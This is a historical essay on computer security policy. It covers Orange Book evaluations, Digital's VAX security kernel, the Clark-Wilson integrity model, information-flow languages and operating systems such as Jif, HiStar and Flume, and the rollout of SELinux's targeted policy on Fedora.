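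Formal proof was the most expensive part. MacKenzie and Pottinger cite an estimate from one early project that a trained specialist could verify two to six lines of code a day, when there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists. This is why even A1 required proof only of a system's design, not its code. SCOMP, the first product to reach A1, sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. Honeywell's marketing staff calculated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent over B3, so the company dropped formal verification from the next version.

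### Digital's VAX security kernel

Digital's attempt at A1 is the most informative failure, because the company tried to avoid the obstacle that had hurt the capability machines. In *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* (1990), Karger, Zurko and colleagues describe a kernel that divided one VAX computer into several virtual machines. Each could run Digital's standard operating systems, VMS or ULTRIX-32, with their usual applications, so customers could have gained mandatory controls without rewriting their software.

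Digital conceived the project in 1981 and had a prototype running by 1984. Developers worked on a machine that was disconnected from the company's network and kept in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, so that nobody could plant a hidden entry point. The finished kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements. A1 did not require verifying the code, which would have taken one specialist between 33 and 100 years at two to six lines a day. Full field tests began in late 1989 and went well.

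Digital cancelled the product in 1990. Lipner, the manager responsible, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the market was too small to repay the cost. The VAX models that the kernel ran on were nearing the end of their commercial life. The developers had left out Ethernet support to save time, and potential customers complained. Many buyers were moving from shared computers to workstations. US export controls would also have hampered sales, even to close NATO allies. Digital planned to address these problems, but each addition would have required more development and evaluation. Some of Lipner's colleagues believed there were enough buyers, and Lipner was explaining his own decision, but the delays and missing features are documented.

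The kernel included Biba's integrity model. Van Vleck reports that Lipner recalls nobody ever using it. This is weak evidence against the model, since the product never went on sale.

### Competing explanations

Lipner blames the policy above all. In his view, the Orange Book led researchers and vendors into "blind alleys", among them mandatory controls that customers did not want. He points to a Naval Research Laboratory experiment with a military message system based on Bell and LaPadula's rules. Users who had to handle mail at several levels found the system almost unusable, and hard to use securely. The usual remedy was to exempt trusted programs from the rules, such as a print spooler that has to read top-secret files and write unclassified data to a printer's queue. But somebody had to verify each exempt program, and the exemptions weakened the model's guarantee.

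The history of Multics supports him. Honeywell included secrecy labels in every copy but set all users and data to the lowest level, so the labels blocked nothing until a customer changed the levels. The Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon, which had asked for the labels, installed six Multics systems and kept data at more than one level on two of them. Commercial customers struggled to find a use for the labels. They already had the software and the labels, so slow evaluation and a shortage of products can't explain their lack of interest.

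Slow evaluation better explains why the top classes stayed nearly empty. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which secure products reached the market late, expensive and behind their ordinary competitors, so few people bought them and the cost per copy rose further. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* (2005) likewise attributes the absence of multilevel security from commercial products to high development costs and few users. Slow evaluation is hard to separate here from a lack of useful software. Digital's kernel could run existing applications but could not join an Ethernet network, partly because Digital would have had to pay for evaluating the networking.

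The government made matters worse by not buying what it had asked for. A person involved in the industry told MacKenzie and Pottinger that tenders would appear to require strong security, but officials would then waive or weaken the requirement. The C2 policy suggests that firmer purchasing rules might have worked, since it soon became difficult for an agency to buy a commercial operating system that had not been through a C2 evaluation. The evaluation figures are inconclusive, however. B1 evaluations grew faster than C2 evaluations after 1990 without a comparable rule, although Lipner warns that repeat evaluations exaggerate the B1 growth. C2 was also much easier to reach, and he leaves open whether vendors would have added its features anyway.

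On balance, poor fit seems to best explain why customers did not use the labels they had. Vendors cancelled products or never started them because evaluation was slow and expensive and government demand was unreliable. Evaluation also did not clearly improve security. Lipner reports that when independent researchers began exposing flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, evaluated products held up no better than others.

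These explanations concern secrecy labels. Integrity labels never had a comparable trial, because the Orange Book gave vendors no reason to build them. Banks, which might have been natural customers, had no clearances from which to derive Biba's levels, and most of the features they asked for were already in the C classes.

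## 1987–2011: Clark-Wilson and the cost of certifying transactions

In April 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney proposed an integrity model based on bookkeeping rather than military clearances. Katzke and Ruthberg (1989), in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, reprint the paper and the debate it started. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses usually care more about correct records than secret ones, because fraud and error can cost them their assets. As evidence, they cited three commercial security packages, RACF, ACF2 and CA-Top Secret. Their C ratings under the Orange Book meant they lacked mandatory controls, yet companies used them widely and thought them effective.

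Bookkeepers relied on two controls long before computers. A well-formed transaction changes the records only in a fixed way that keeps them consistent with one another. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a clerk who writes a cheque makes one entry in the cash account and a matching one in accounts payable, so a missing entry shows up when someone balances the books. Separation of duty divides a task among several people so that none of them can commit fraud alone. It also helps keep the records consistent with events outside the computer, such as the arrival of goods, which the computer cannot check directly.

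Clark and Wilson wanted to restrict which programs could change a record and which people could run each program. Military labels could not express either restriction. They determine who may write to a file, but anyone with that permission can write whatever they like.

### The nine rules

The model protects constrained data items, such as account balances. Everything else, including anything a user has just typed, is an unconstrained data item. Only a transformation procedure, a program that carries out a well-formed transaction, may change constrained items. An integrity verification procedure checks that those items are in a valid state. Young's *The Clark-Wilson Model* gives the example of a bank, where the day's opening funds plus deposits minus withdrawals should equal the closing funds.

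People certify that a system meets the five C rules, and the computer enforces the four E rules.

| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| C1 | Verification procedures correctly establish that all constrained items are valid when they run. |
| C2 | Each transformation procedure takes constrained items from one valid state to another. The certifier lists the sets of items for which this holds. |
| C3 | The assignment of procedures to users satisfies separation of duty. |
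| C4 | Each transformation procedure writes enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what it did. |
| C5 | A transformation procedure that takes unconstrained input either turns it into valid constrained data or rejects it, whatever the input. |
| E1 | Only transformation procedures certified for a constrained item can change it. |
| E2 | The system keeps a list of triples (user, procedure, set of constrained items) and allows only those combinations. |
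| E3 | The system authenticates every user who tries to run a transformation procedure. |
| E4 | Only someone with authority to certify a procedure can change its lists, and that person cannot run it. |

Clark and Wilson argued by induction that these rules preserve integrity. Suppose a verification procedure finds the system in a valid state s₀. If every transformation procedure takes valid states to valid states, then T₁(s₀) is valid, so T₂(T₁(s₀)) is valid, and so on for any sequence. The procedures must also run one at a time, or as if they did, because a half-finished transaction can leave the books unbalanced.

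### A purchase order

Clark and Wilson divided a purchase into four steps. A company ordering 20 chairs at $100 each might assign them as follows.

| Employee | Transformation procedure | Constrained items it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing manager | Authorise the order | Orders |
| Storeroom clerk | Record the arrival of the chairs | Receipts, inventory |
| Accounts clerk | Record the arrival of the invoice | Invoices |
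| Supervisor | Authorise payment | Cash account, accounts payable |

When the accounts clerk types in the supplier's invoice, the text is unconstrained. The procedure checks that the supplier exists, that the order number matches an authorised order and that the total is $2,000. If the details pass, it creates a constrained invoice record. Otherwise it rejects them. Raising the integrity of data in this way is called endorsement. Under Biba's rules, only a trusted process exempt from them could do this. Clark and Wilson thought that was unrealistic for something as common as data entry, so they made endorsement part of their model through rule C5.

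Endorsement cannot show that the chairs arrived, since a dishonest supplier can send a correct invoice and no chairs. The payment procedure therefore also checks for the storeroom clerk's receipt. An employee who could run all four procedures could order from a fictitious company, record a false delivery and authorise the payment, and the books would still balance. A verification procedure that counted the chairs would reveal the loss, but only after the company had paid. Separation of duty is meant to prevent this fraud. It fails if the employees conspire, though a company can make conspiracy harder by choosing at random who handles each step.

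### What people had to certify

Most programs running on a verified kernel that enforces Bell and LaPadula's rules can be untrusted, but Clark and Wilson's model requires trust in every program that changes important data. In the papers that Katzke and Ruthberg collected, one working group pointed out that no single component could enforce the model, because it depended on each application's procedures being correct.

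For the purchasing system, a certifier would have to examine all four procedures under rules C2 and C4, and test whether the invoice procedure could handle every possible input. Clark and Wilson described certification as usually manual, complex and prone to error, and said it had to be repeated after every change to a program. If the company began accepting invoices in foreign currencies, for example, the certifier would have to re-examine the invoice and payment procedures.

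The programs also contained some of the policy. The system had no record of the sequence in which procedures should run, so the payment procedure itself had to check for the purchase order, receipt and invoice. The certifier had to find those checks in the code and confirm that they were correct.

The work of checking separation of duty grows faster than the number of procedures, because the certifier must consider which combinations are dangerous. Ten procedures make 45 pairs, and 200 make 19,900. One working group warned that certifying the absence of conflicts would become overwhelming once a system had hundreds of data objects and its access lists changed often.

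Clark and Wilson were willing to accept a broad range of certification methods, not just formal proof. Proving code correct at a few lines a day would have been far too expensive for most businesses.

### The 1987 workshop

In October 1987, 38 researchers, system designers, security managers and consultants met at Bentley College in Massachusetts to discuss the Clark-Wilson model. Earl Boebert reported that the group on assurance considered the enforcement rules a solved problem, because several existing or planned systems, including two capability designs, could apply them, but that it had doubts about certification.

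The group most doubted the induction. If "valid" means only that the books balance, users can put money in the wrong accounts while every transaction preserves validity. A useful definition would have to cover much more, and the group doubted that correct individual transactions would then guarantee a correct system. It also questioned how much verification procedures would help, since programmers would probably base them on the same specification as the transformation procedures, and both would miss the same cases.

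Businesses also change too often for certification to keep up. A company may require one signature on cheques under $1,000 and two on larger ones, so the separation of duties depends on the data. A reorganisation can change who holds which duty. Honeywell was using similar structures in LOCK, a secure computer it was developing, and found that even very simple applications produced large numbers of procedures and constrained items.

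Robert Courtney, whose comments Katzke and Ruthberg included, argued that an approach that made existing applications obsolete would create more integrity problems than it could solve. Customers had invested billions of dollars in those applications, so no major vendor could support such an approach, and new controls would have to work alongside old code.

The organisers allowed only negative comments in the closing session, which partly explains its gloomy outcome. Participants rejected a draft conclusion that the model was a coherent and useful foundation. Donn Parker and Peter Neumann, who summarised the workshop, wrote that nobody had produced a significant example showing that such a model was even viable.

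William Murray, however, had submitted a paper describing IBM's Advanced Administrative System, a sales and marketing system begun in 1966. It had tens of thousands of users and processed hundreds of thousands of transactions a day. Users could change data only through approved transactions, and programmers worked on a separate system. Before a new transaction went into service, its developer, owner and maintainer all certified that it met the specification. Murray concluded that by the time of the workshop the system followed all nine rules, although IBM began it long before Clark and Wilson wrote them.

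Murray worked at the same firm as Wilson, and he gave no figures on how many errors certification caught or what it cost. Still, the size of the system is good evidence that the rules were practical for a large business. IBM had an advantage over most companies because it had designed the whole system around approved transactions and did not need to run anyone else's software on it.

IBM also found a way to automate part of rule C3. Auditors complained after an early audit that some users had conflicting powers. The number of transaction types kept growing, and managers could not be expected to know every conflict. IBM asked the owner of each transaction to list the others that the same person should not hold. The developers intended this "conflict matrix" only as advice, but later audits found too many exceptions, so the system began to block conflicts unless a senior security administrator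 approved them. People still had to identify the conflicts, but they no longer had to look for them each time a manager gave an employee a new power.

Murray reported in another paper that rigid rules could backfire. Some applications banned combinations of powers that certain employees needed for their jobs, so managers innocently gave those employees a second user identity. This left the controls "hopelessly confused if not compromised". Certifying the programs more carefully would not have prevented this usability failure.

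Clark and Wilson accepted much of the criticism. They agreed that "framework" might be a better word than "model" and said separation of duty was probably the model's least understood part. They thought the most important next step was to automate the work that the model left to people.

### Could labels do the same job?

Clark and Wilson claimed that labels alone could not enforce their rules. Steve Lipner had already tried to adapt labels to business in 1982, using categories to separate ordinary users from system programmers and to reserve production data for approved programs. According to Clark and Wilson, his scheme could link users to programs and, separately, users to data, but it could not specify which programs were allowed to change a particular item. Young considers Lipner's scheme workable but not necessarily a good fit.

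At the workshop, Theodore Lee of Trusted Information Systems proposed giving each transformation procedure two labels. The first, v-min, states what markings its input must carry, and the second, a-max, states what kinds of data it may change. Leaving out a special case for reading, his rules for a procedure S and an object O are:

- S may read O if v-min(S) ⊆ label(O).
- S may write O if label(O) ⊆ a-max(S).

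In the purchasing example, the invoice procedure would have v-min = {accounts clerk} and a-max = {invoices}, so it could read what the clerk typed and write an invoice record. The clerk's label would be {accounts clerk}, so the clerk could not change the invoice file directly.

William Shockley of Gemini Computers went further and gave every constrained item and every procedure its own categories. These labels could not fully express rule E2, so he added a protected table of triples for the system to consult before starting a procedure. Both schemes treated transformation procedures as trusted programs that could move data between labels, so the labels did not reduce the work of certifying each procedure.

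Boebert and Richard Kain had argued in 1985 that integrity levels were impractical because they relied on so many trusted exceptions. Their alternative, type enforcement, used a table listing which groups of programs could read or write each type of data. SELinux later adopted type enforcement.

*Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (Nash and Poland, 1990) described an ordinary business rule that Lee's labels could not enforce. A purchasing officer normally verifies invoices but may also enter them when the clerks fall behind. The officer must not verify an invoice he or she entered. Lee's labels refer to roles, so they must either stop officers from entering any invoices or let them verify their own.

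Nash and Poland solved this by recording in each item's label who had carried out each transaction on it. If Ann enters invoice 17, the system will not let her verify it, but she can verify invoice 18 if Ben entered it. Shockley's extra check could also have enforced this rule, but Nash and Poland pointed out that the check would then be the main control and the labels secondary. On this point, Clark and Wilson were right that businesses needed a separate mechanism.

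Nash and Poland also accounted for staff being away at lunch. Suppose Carol has verified an invoice and is the only person present who can authorise payment. Another qualified employee can repeat the verification and take responsibility for it, which frees Carol to authorise the payment. They warned that without this option, staff would borrow each other's passwords.

### Survival in business practice

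Businesses use controls that resemble the model, but much of the influence went from existing practice to the model. Clark and Wilson noted that most modern databases could already make simultaneous transactions behave as if they ran one after another, and their argument depended on this. Because the model drew on databases, their transactions are not evidence that anyone adopted it. A database transaction also does not have to satisfy the certification rules, so it can run to completion and still pay the wrong supplier.

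In Katzke and Ruthberg's collection of papers, Murray listed standard tests of good business practice. One is that an employee who can add suppliers should not also approve their invoices. Accounting software that enforces this rule may also be following auditors' long-standing advice rather than Clark and Wilson's model.

The RGL250, a hand-held device for authenticating payment instructions, shows how far practice could differ from the Clark-Wilson model. A clerk entered the details, and two officers from different teams had to approve them before the device produced a code proving the message was genuine. Nash and Poland reported that several thousand were in use and that auditors widely accepted them. But the device enforced separation of duty only where the auditors thought it mattered. Clerks did not have to identify themselves because the organisation held the approving officers responsible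 for any mistakes, and this broke rule E3.

The Clark-Wilson model had its clearest influence on later security research, where engineers used it to decide which programs on an ordinary computer could safely accept untrusted input.

### Attempts to cut the cost

Operating systems had the same problem with input as accounting systems. A program that accepts remote logins must read data from strangers, so Biba's strict rules would prevent it from running at a high integrity level. Clark and Wilson's rules allow it to run at that level if it checks the data properly, but proving that it does takes a lot of work.

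In 2003, Jaeger, Sailer and Zhang's *Analyzing Integrity Protection in the SELinux Example Policy* used a tool, Gokyo, to narrow down the work by testing SELinux's example policy against Biba's rules and listing the conflicts. People could then decide how to resolve each one. Where a trusted program needed untrusted input, they could use Clark and Wilson's approach. The paper proposed a trusted core of 30 subject types (classes of program with the same permissions), but more work was needed to show that the core was protected.

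*Toward Automated Information-Flow Integrity Verification for Security-Critical Applications* (Shankar, Jaeger and Sailer, 2006) introduced a weaker model called CW-Lite. It kept Clark and Wilson's limits on the flow of data between programs but dropped the requirement to verify each program formally. Instead, developers marked the places where a trusted program filtered untrusted input, and the system allowed such input only there. Software tools helped find these places and checked the access policy for other routes untrusted input could take, such as a scheduled script through which an untrusted program might change the settings of the remote login service.

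The tools found several errors of this kind in the standard SELinux policies for OpenSSH, which handles remote logins, and vsftpd, a file-transfer server. Shankar and colleagues then fixed the errors. Automated checking was therefore useful on real software, but CW-Lite guarantees less than the original model. It confirms that untrusted data passes through a filter, and the developer must make sure that the filter works.

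*Transforming commodity security policies to enforce Clark-Wilson integrity* (Muthukumaran, Rueda and colleagues, 2012) extended the analysis from single programs to several connected machines. Its mostly automated method combined the machines' existing access policies and found where programs needed to check incoming data. The test system, a web application running on virtual machines with Ubuntu Linux and SELinux, needed only 27 additional checks to cover threats from remote attackers across the whole system. Approximating Clark and Wilson's model also required checks for another 20 local threats.

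These numbers are small for a system with so many programs, which suggests that finding the places to check need not be a major obstacle. But they come from one application and exclude the work of writing correct checks, which rule C5 left to people.

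## 1997–2010: Information-flow languages and how much labelling they required

Clark and Wilson relied on people to read each program and confirm that it handled data properly. Other researchers wanted compilers and operating systems to do part of this checking by tracking labelled data as programs copied and combined it. The theory dates from the 1970s, but usable languages and operating systems based on it did not appear until the late 1990s. Several developers of these systems recorded how much work the labels took.

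### Denning's lattice

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave every object in a system a security class, which works like a label. An object can be as large as a file or as small as a single variable. A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B. A value computed from several objects takes the join of their classes, so a program may store f(a₁, …, aₙ) in b only if

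class(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ class(aₙ) → class(b).

Denning derived the lattice by requiring the policy to be consistent. If a program may copy a into b and b into c, the policy must also let it copy a straight into c, because the result is the same. If it may store a + b in c, the policy must also let it store a alone in c, since b could be zero. A sequence of statements is therefore secure whenever each statement is secure, so a compiler can check a program piece by piece.

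The harder problem is that a program can reveal a value without copying it. Suppose a payroll program contains these five lines:

```
1  secret int salary = readSalary();
2  public int copy = 0;
3  public int flag = 0;
4  copy = salary + 100;
5  if (salary > 80000) flag = 1;
```

Line 4 is a direct flow, which Denning calls explicit. The join of a secret salary and a public constant is secret, so the result may not go into a public variable. Line 5 is what Denning calls an implicit flow. It stores only the constant 1, but anyone who reads the flag afterwards learns whether the salary is above 80,000.

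To catch it, the checker keeps a label for the program's current position, called the program-counter label. When the program enters a branch, this label rises to include the condition's label, and it drops back when the branch ends. Inside the branch on line 5, even the constant 1 therefore counts as secret, and the checker rejects the assignment. Integrity works the same way, so if an untrusted value decides which branch runs, whatever the program assigns there is untrusted too.

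J. S. Fenton had proposed the program-counter label for an imaginary computer that checked flows as it ran. Run-time checks are enough when each variable's label is fixed, but they can fail when labels change with the data, as Fenton showed with a short program. Here a is secret, while b and c start out public:

```
b = false; c = false;
if (not a) c = true;
if (not c) b = true;
```

| Value of a | After the first test | After the second test |
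|---|---|---|
| true | c is still false and public | b becomes true and stays public |
| false | c becomes true and secret | b is still false and public |

Either way, b ends up equal to a but labelled public. The computer raises a variable's label only when it executes an assignment, so the labels don't reflect what the program reveals by skipping one. A compiler can analyse both branches and make c's label rise whichever one runs. Garby, Gordon and Sands found the same leak in CaMeL, a system for securing AI agents (*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, 2026).

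Denning preferred to check programs at compile time, which also avoids slowing them down. Dorothy and Peter Denning's *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (1977) described the check as simple enough to build into most existing compilers. But the programmer had to declare a class for every object the program used.

### JFlow and Jif

More than twenty years later, *JFlow* (Myers, 1999) presented what seemed to be the first practical language with this kind of checking. Myers thought static flow analysis had not been widely adopted largely because earlier versions were too limited or restrictive for real programs. In the Dennings' design, for example, any exception (a run-time error that a program can normally handle) ended the program, because other ways of handling exceptions seemed to leak information.

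JFlow extended Java by adding labels to its types, using a form of label that Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov had introduced in 1997. Each label contains one or more policies, and each policy names an owner and the readers that owner allows. For example, `int{Alice: Bob}` is an integer that Alice owns and that only she and Bob may read. If a program combines data labelled `{Alice: Bob, Carol}` with data labelled `{Dave: Carol, Erin}`, the result carries both policies, so only Carol may read it.

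Declassification is divided in the same way. Code running with Alice's authority can relax her policy, but Dave's still applies. Earlier systems had left declassification to a program that everyone had to trust.

JFlow also reduced the number of labels programmers had to write. The compiler inferred labels for local variables and filled in defaults elsewhere, and a method with unlabelled arguments accepted data with any label. In Myers's example, a class that checks passwords needed only three additions to the equivalent Java code. One labelled the stored passwords, another gave the class authority over them, and the third declassified the answer.

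For the third addition, every answer reveals a little about the password, and someone who tries enough guesses will find it. The programmer has to decide that this leak is small enough to accept, because the compiler cannot make that judgement.

After checking the labels, the JFlow compiler removed most of them and produced ordinary Java, so programs ran at almost full speed. But existing Java libraries had no labels, so programmers had to wrap them in new code that supplied some. JFlow also left out several Java features that could leak information, such as static variables.

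### Writing applications in Jif

JFlow developed into Jif, and the best record of what programmers had to do to use Jif comes from an online poker game. *Security-Typed Languages for Implementation of Cryptographic Protocols* (2005), by Askarov and Sabelfeld, describes a two-player game that uses cryptography to shuffle and deal, so the players need no trusted dealer. At 4,500 lines, it was then the largest program written in an information-flow language, and the previous two had 500 and 800 lines.

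Askarov, then a graduate student, wrote the game in Java in about 60 hours. He spent 150 hours converting it to Jif and another 80 on a version in which the players ran as separate processes. These figures exclude the time he spent learning Jif. The conversion took two and a half times as long as writing the original, though this was one programmer and one unusually security-sensitive program.

Much of the work was rewriting code rather than labelling it. A label on one variable spread to the declarations of the methods that used it, and Askarov had to revise the code repeatedly. Jif also required him to deal with every possible run-time exception, because an exception can reveal a secret. For instance, if a method fails when it divides by a secret number, the failure reveals to its caller that the number was zero. Complex data structures needed special code to copy them element by element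 whenever their labels changed.

The finished game had 14 declassifications in its main class:

| What the program released | Declassifications |
|---|---|
| Public keys and parameters | 2 |
| Signatures, encrypted cards and other protocol data | 8 |
| Whether drawing a card had succeeded | 1 |
| Secret keys and shuffles, so that players could check for cheating | 3 |

Reviewers could concentrate on these 14 places instead of reading all 4,500 lines for leaks. The conversion also exposed potential leaks through exceptions in the Java version. But the last three releases are safe only after the game has ended, and Jif could not express a rule about time, so Askarov and Sabelfeld added a run-time flag, called a seal, to stop the program from releasing the keys early.

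Reviewers also had to trust the labels that programmers had written for Java's existing libraries, because the compiler did not check those labels against the library code. The labels distributed with Jif for Java's array-copying routine were wrong, so the compiler would accept a program that used the routine to copy a secret array into a public one.

Hicks, Ahmadizadeh and McDaniel (2006), in *From languages to systems*, described JPmail, a secure email system written in Jif, as the first real-world application in an information-flow language. They called earlier applications "toy" programs. Jif gave them rudimentary tools for controlling flows, but they needed further tools, services and language extensions to enforce a realistic email policy. Such a policy depends on who is writing to whom, so enforcing it took more than labelling the program's variables.

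### Labels that miss the policy

A program can pass every check and still break the policy its programmer intended. *You Sank My Battleship!* (Stoughton, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) examined a version of the board game Battleship written by Jif's developers. Each player's board was secret from the opponent, and a method declassified each square when the opponent fired at it. The researchers found it easy to write a dishonest player that passed Jif's checks and lied about whether a shot had hit. Jif's rules required both players to trust the method that reported hits, but the compiler could not check whether that trust was deserved.

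Stoughton and colleagues then wrote three other versions of the game. In the first, a trusted referee was given both boards. The other two had no referee. One used information-flow control, and the other used access control.

| Version | Trusted lines | Untrusted lines |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted referee | 480 | 500 |
| Information-flow control | 850 | 580 |
| Access control | 610 | 550 |

Information-flow control is meant to reduce how much code people must audit, but the version that used it had the most trusted code. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers wrote that version in Haskell and the other two versions in Concurrent ML. It still suggests that tracking flows may not save auditors any work when a small program has a complicated policy.

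### Asbestos, HiStar and Flume

Three research operating systems of the 2000s applied labels to larger units than variables. Asbestos controlled messages between processes (running programs), HiStar labelled every object its kernel managed, and Flume labelled whole processes on ordinary Linux. Programmers could keep their usual languages. Like Jif, these systems were decentralized, so any program could create labels for its own data and decide who could remove them.

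*Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (2011) illustrates the approach with ClamAV, an open-source virus scanner of more than 40,000 lines. A virus scanner must read all of a user's files, and an attacker who takes it over could send them anywhere. On Linux, the compromised scanner could open a network connection, leave data in a temporary file for its update program to send out, or signal data by changing its process title.

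HiStar's developers labelled the user's files with a secrecy category. To read them, the scanner must take on that category, and the kernel then stops it from sending anything to the network or the update program. A new 110-line program, wrap, starts the scanner and has the right to remove the category, so it can report the result to the user. If wrap is correct, the scanner cannot leak the files, whatever bugs it contains.

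Flume's main test was MoinMoin, a wiki with 91,000 lines of Python. In *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions*, Krohn, Yip and colleagues (2007) counted 41 places where the wiki checked whether a user could read a page and 19 where it checked whether the user could change one. A programmer who forgot one check could expose private pages, and public records listed at least five recent flaws that bypassed the checks.

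Under Flume, a small launcher starts a new wiki process for each request and labels the process with the sender's tags. If a bug makes the wiki fetch Alice's private page while serving Bob, the process must add Alice's tag before it can read the page. The launcher can remove Bob's tag but not Alice's, so it cannot pass the output to Bob's browser. Two of the known flaws remained in the Flume version of the wiki, but they could no longer reveal private data.

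Krohn and colleagues changed about 1,000 lines of the wiki, roughly 1 percent, and wrote about 1,000 more for the launcher. They did not have to understand all of the wiki's code. These are much smaller changes than Jif required:

| Program | System | Original size | Reported work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password checker | JFlow | One short class | 3 annotations |
| Poker game | Jif | 4,500 lines in Jif | 150 hours to convert, 14 declassifications in the main class |
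| MoinMoin | Flume | 91,000 lines | About 1,000 lines changed and 1,000 added |
| ClamAV | HiStar | Over 40,000 lines | 110-line launcher, plus labels on the user's files |

These savings had drawbacks. Flume's wiki handled 43 percent fewer read requests and 34 percent fewer write requests per second than the original. Flume also added about 21,500 lines of trusted code on top of Linux, which itself had to be trusted. Asbestos and HiStar had new kernels, so they needed less trusted code but did not automatically get new hardware support and other improvements as Linux developed.

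Changing labels automatically caused a further problem because, as Denning had warned, a change of label can itself carry a message, for example when a file disappears from a user's view. HiStar and Flume therefore required programs to request changes to their labels. In *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System*, Krohn and Tromer argue that Asbestos's design was inherently open to hidden channels that could carry a lot of data, and prove that Flume's was not.

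### Why few programmers used them

In 2004, Steve Zdancewic, who had worked on Jif, wrote that information-flow mechanisms had "not been widely (or even narrowly!) used", in a passage that Askarov and Sabelfeld quote. This was not due to a lack of research, since a 2003 survey cited about 150 papers. Runtime overhead is also a poor explanation for Jif's limited use, because Jif did most of its checking before a program ran.

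Zdancewic attributed much of the low adoption to policies, arguing that researchers lacked the tools to describe the policies people wanted and the right high-level concepts for stating them. Stoughton and colleagues thought this was still true ten years later, when capturing an informal policy could take dozens or hundreds of Jif annotations. These are the views of researchers in the field, not of the ordinary programmers who ignored it, but the case studies support them. JPmail needed extra tools to express its policy, and the poker game needed a seal because Jif had no way to specify when a release was safe.

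Poor diagnostics made the work harder. Askarov and Sabelfeld complained that Jif lacked debugging tools and thorough documentation, so programmers had to debug an ordinary Java version first. The compiler could also report an error some distance from its cause. In one of their examples, it rejects a line that reads public input because an earlier call to a method that handles secrets raised the program-counter label. The programmer has to work this out and move the read above the call.

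Better tools could explain compiler errors, but runtime errors are harder to explain because a detailed message may leak the secret that caused the error. Askarov and Sabelfeld told the calling code only whether an operation had failed. Flume could silently discard messages between processes with different labels. Denning had already written in 1976 that hiding illegal operations from a program's owner would prevent leaks but obstruct debugging.

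Label inference reduces the number of labels programmers have to write, as the password checker shows, and Askarov and Sabelfeld found it particularly helpful. But it only works out what follows from labels that someone has already chosen. A person must still decide that a shuffled deck is secret and that players may see the shuffle once the game is over. Even with inference, the poker game took 150 hours to convert.

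The other answer is to use coarse labels that cover a whole process, which Myers had rejected in 1999 because they lead to label creep. Flume limited the problem by starting a new process for every request, so that one user's data did not taint another's. This suited MoinMoin, a wiki that already worked that way. But in published benchmarks, MoinMoin ran about ten times faster when a single long-running process served many requests. To get that speed under Flume, the developers would have had to keep a separate process for each combination of labels in use.

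Krohn and colleagues left out the wiki's hit counters, search indexing and translation into other languages, because these features used shared files and failed with permission errors under the labels. A process that has read Alice's private page is not allowed to update a counter that everyone can see, because the new total would reveal that someone had opened the page. Each feature would have needed its own declassifier, and someone would have had to decide what that declassifier could safely release.

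Coarse labels therefore greatly reduced the annotation work, but developers still had to make decisions about policy. Asbestos, HiStar and Flume all remained research systems. Their failure to spread further than Jif does not show whether the number of annotations was the main obstacle, or how much the remaining policy work mattered, because they had other drawbacks. Asbestos and HiStar each required a new operating system, and Flume slowed its main application by more than a third.

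## 2000–2026: Mandatory access control on Linux, Windows and phones

In December 2000, the US National Security Agency released Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux). It added mandatory access control to an operating system that already had users, applications and hardware support, which Asbestos and HiStar never had. It also came with an example policy, so administrators did not have to write every rule. SELinux now runs on billions of phones, but its developers first had to scale it back on ordinary Linux computers.

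### Type enforcement

SELinux gives every running program a type, called its domain, and gives every file, device and network port a type as well. The policy lists what each domain may do to each type. In simplified form, one permission from the example policy reads:

```
allow initrc_t etc_t:file read;
```

Here `initrc_t` is the domain of the scripts that start the system's services, and `etc_t` is the type of ordinary configuration files. The rule lets the scripts read those files but not change them, and it grants nothing to programs in other domains. SELinux denies any access that no rule allows. Even a domain called `example_t` has no access to objects of type `example_t` until a rule grants it, as the tutorial *Mandatory Access Control with SELinux* notes. Ordinary Unix permissions still apply, so both systems must allow an access. Even a web server running as root, the normally all-powerful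 Unix user, can do only what its domain allows.

Types have no ranking, unlike Biba's levels, so a policy can let one checking program both read downloads and write approved files while denying every other program that combination. But whoever writes the policy has to consider all the possible interactions between types, as Ross Anderson notes in *Multilevel security*.

*Analysis Implementation*, part of the 2003 study that tested the example policy against Biba's rules, counts over 50,000 policy statements. They cover more than 700 subject types and attributes (named groups of types), 40,000 permissions and 100,000 assignments of permissions to types.

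The rule about configuration files was itself one of the conflicts. The program that creates user accounts could write to files of type `etc_t`, so if it was less trustworthy than the startup scripts, it could feed them bad data. Jaeger and colleagues resolved such conflicts in several ways:

| Trusted program | Less trusted program | What connects them | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup scripts | Account-creation program | Configuration files | Trust the account-creation program too |
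| Kernel | Web cache, directory server and others | Network sockets | Check the incoming data |
| Startup scripts | Mouse service | The mouse device | Leave the mouse service off the system |
| Remote login service | Many programs | Users' terminals | Change the policy |

The whole policy contained too many conflicts to consider at once, but the researchers could work through them in small groups because fixing one never undid the fix for another. Jaeger (2003) concluded that Unix systems were not designed to meet Biba's rules.

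### Fedora's targeted policy

Fedora, a free Linux distribution sponsored by Red Hat, was the first large test of SELinux on computers that its developers did not control. Dan Walsh, a Red Hat engineer, wrote in *What is SELinux targeted policy?* (September 2004) that the developers tried to add the NSA's strict policy to Fedora Core 2 and found hundreds of problems in it. Users had customised their systems in ways nobody expected, and SELinux then conflicted with the rest of the operating system.

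Many people turned SELinux off. Walters (2004), in *please try SELinux again*, reported from conversations at his office that a high percentage of Fedora developers had disabled it during a test release of Core 2. He asked them to turn it back on, because anyone who upgraded with SELinux still disabled would not be testing its replacement.

The replacement was the targeted policy, which Fedora Core 3 enabled by default. It confined only nine daemons, which are background programs that mostly serve network requests. They included the Apache web server, the `named` server that translates internet names into addresses, and `ntpd`, which keeps the clock accurate. Most other programs ran in a domain called `unconfined_t`, where they were subject only to ordinary Unix security. When the system started `named`, for instance, the new process moved from `unconfined_t` into the restricted domain `named_t`.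 If the rules stopped Apache from working as an administrator wanted, they could be turned off for Apache alone and kept on for the other eight daemons.

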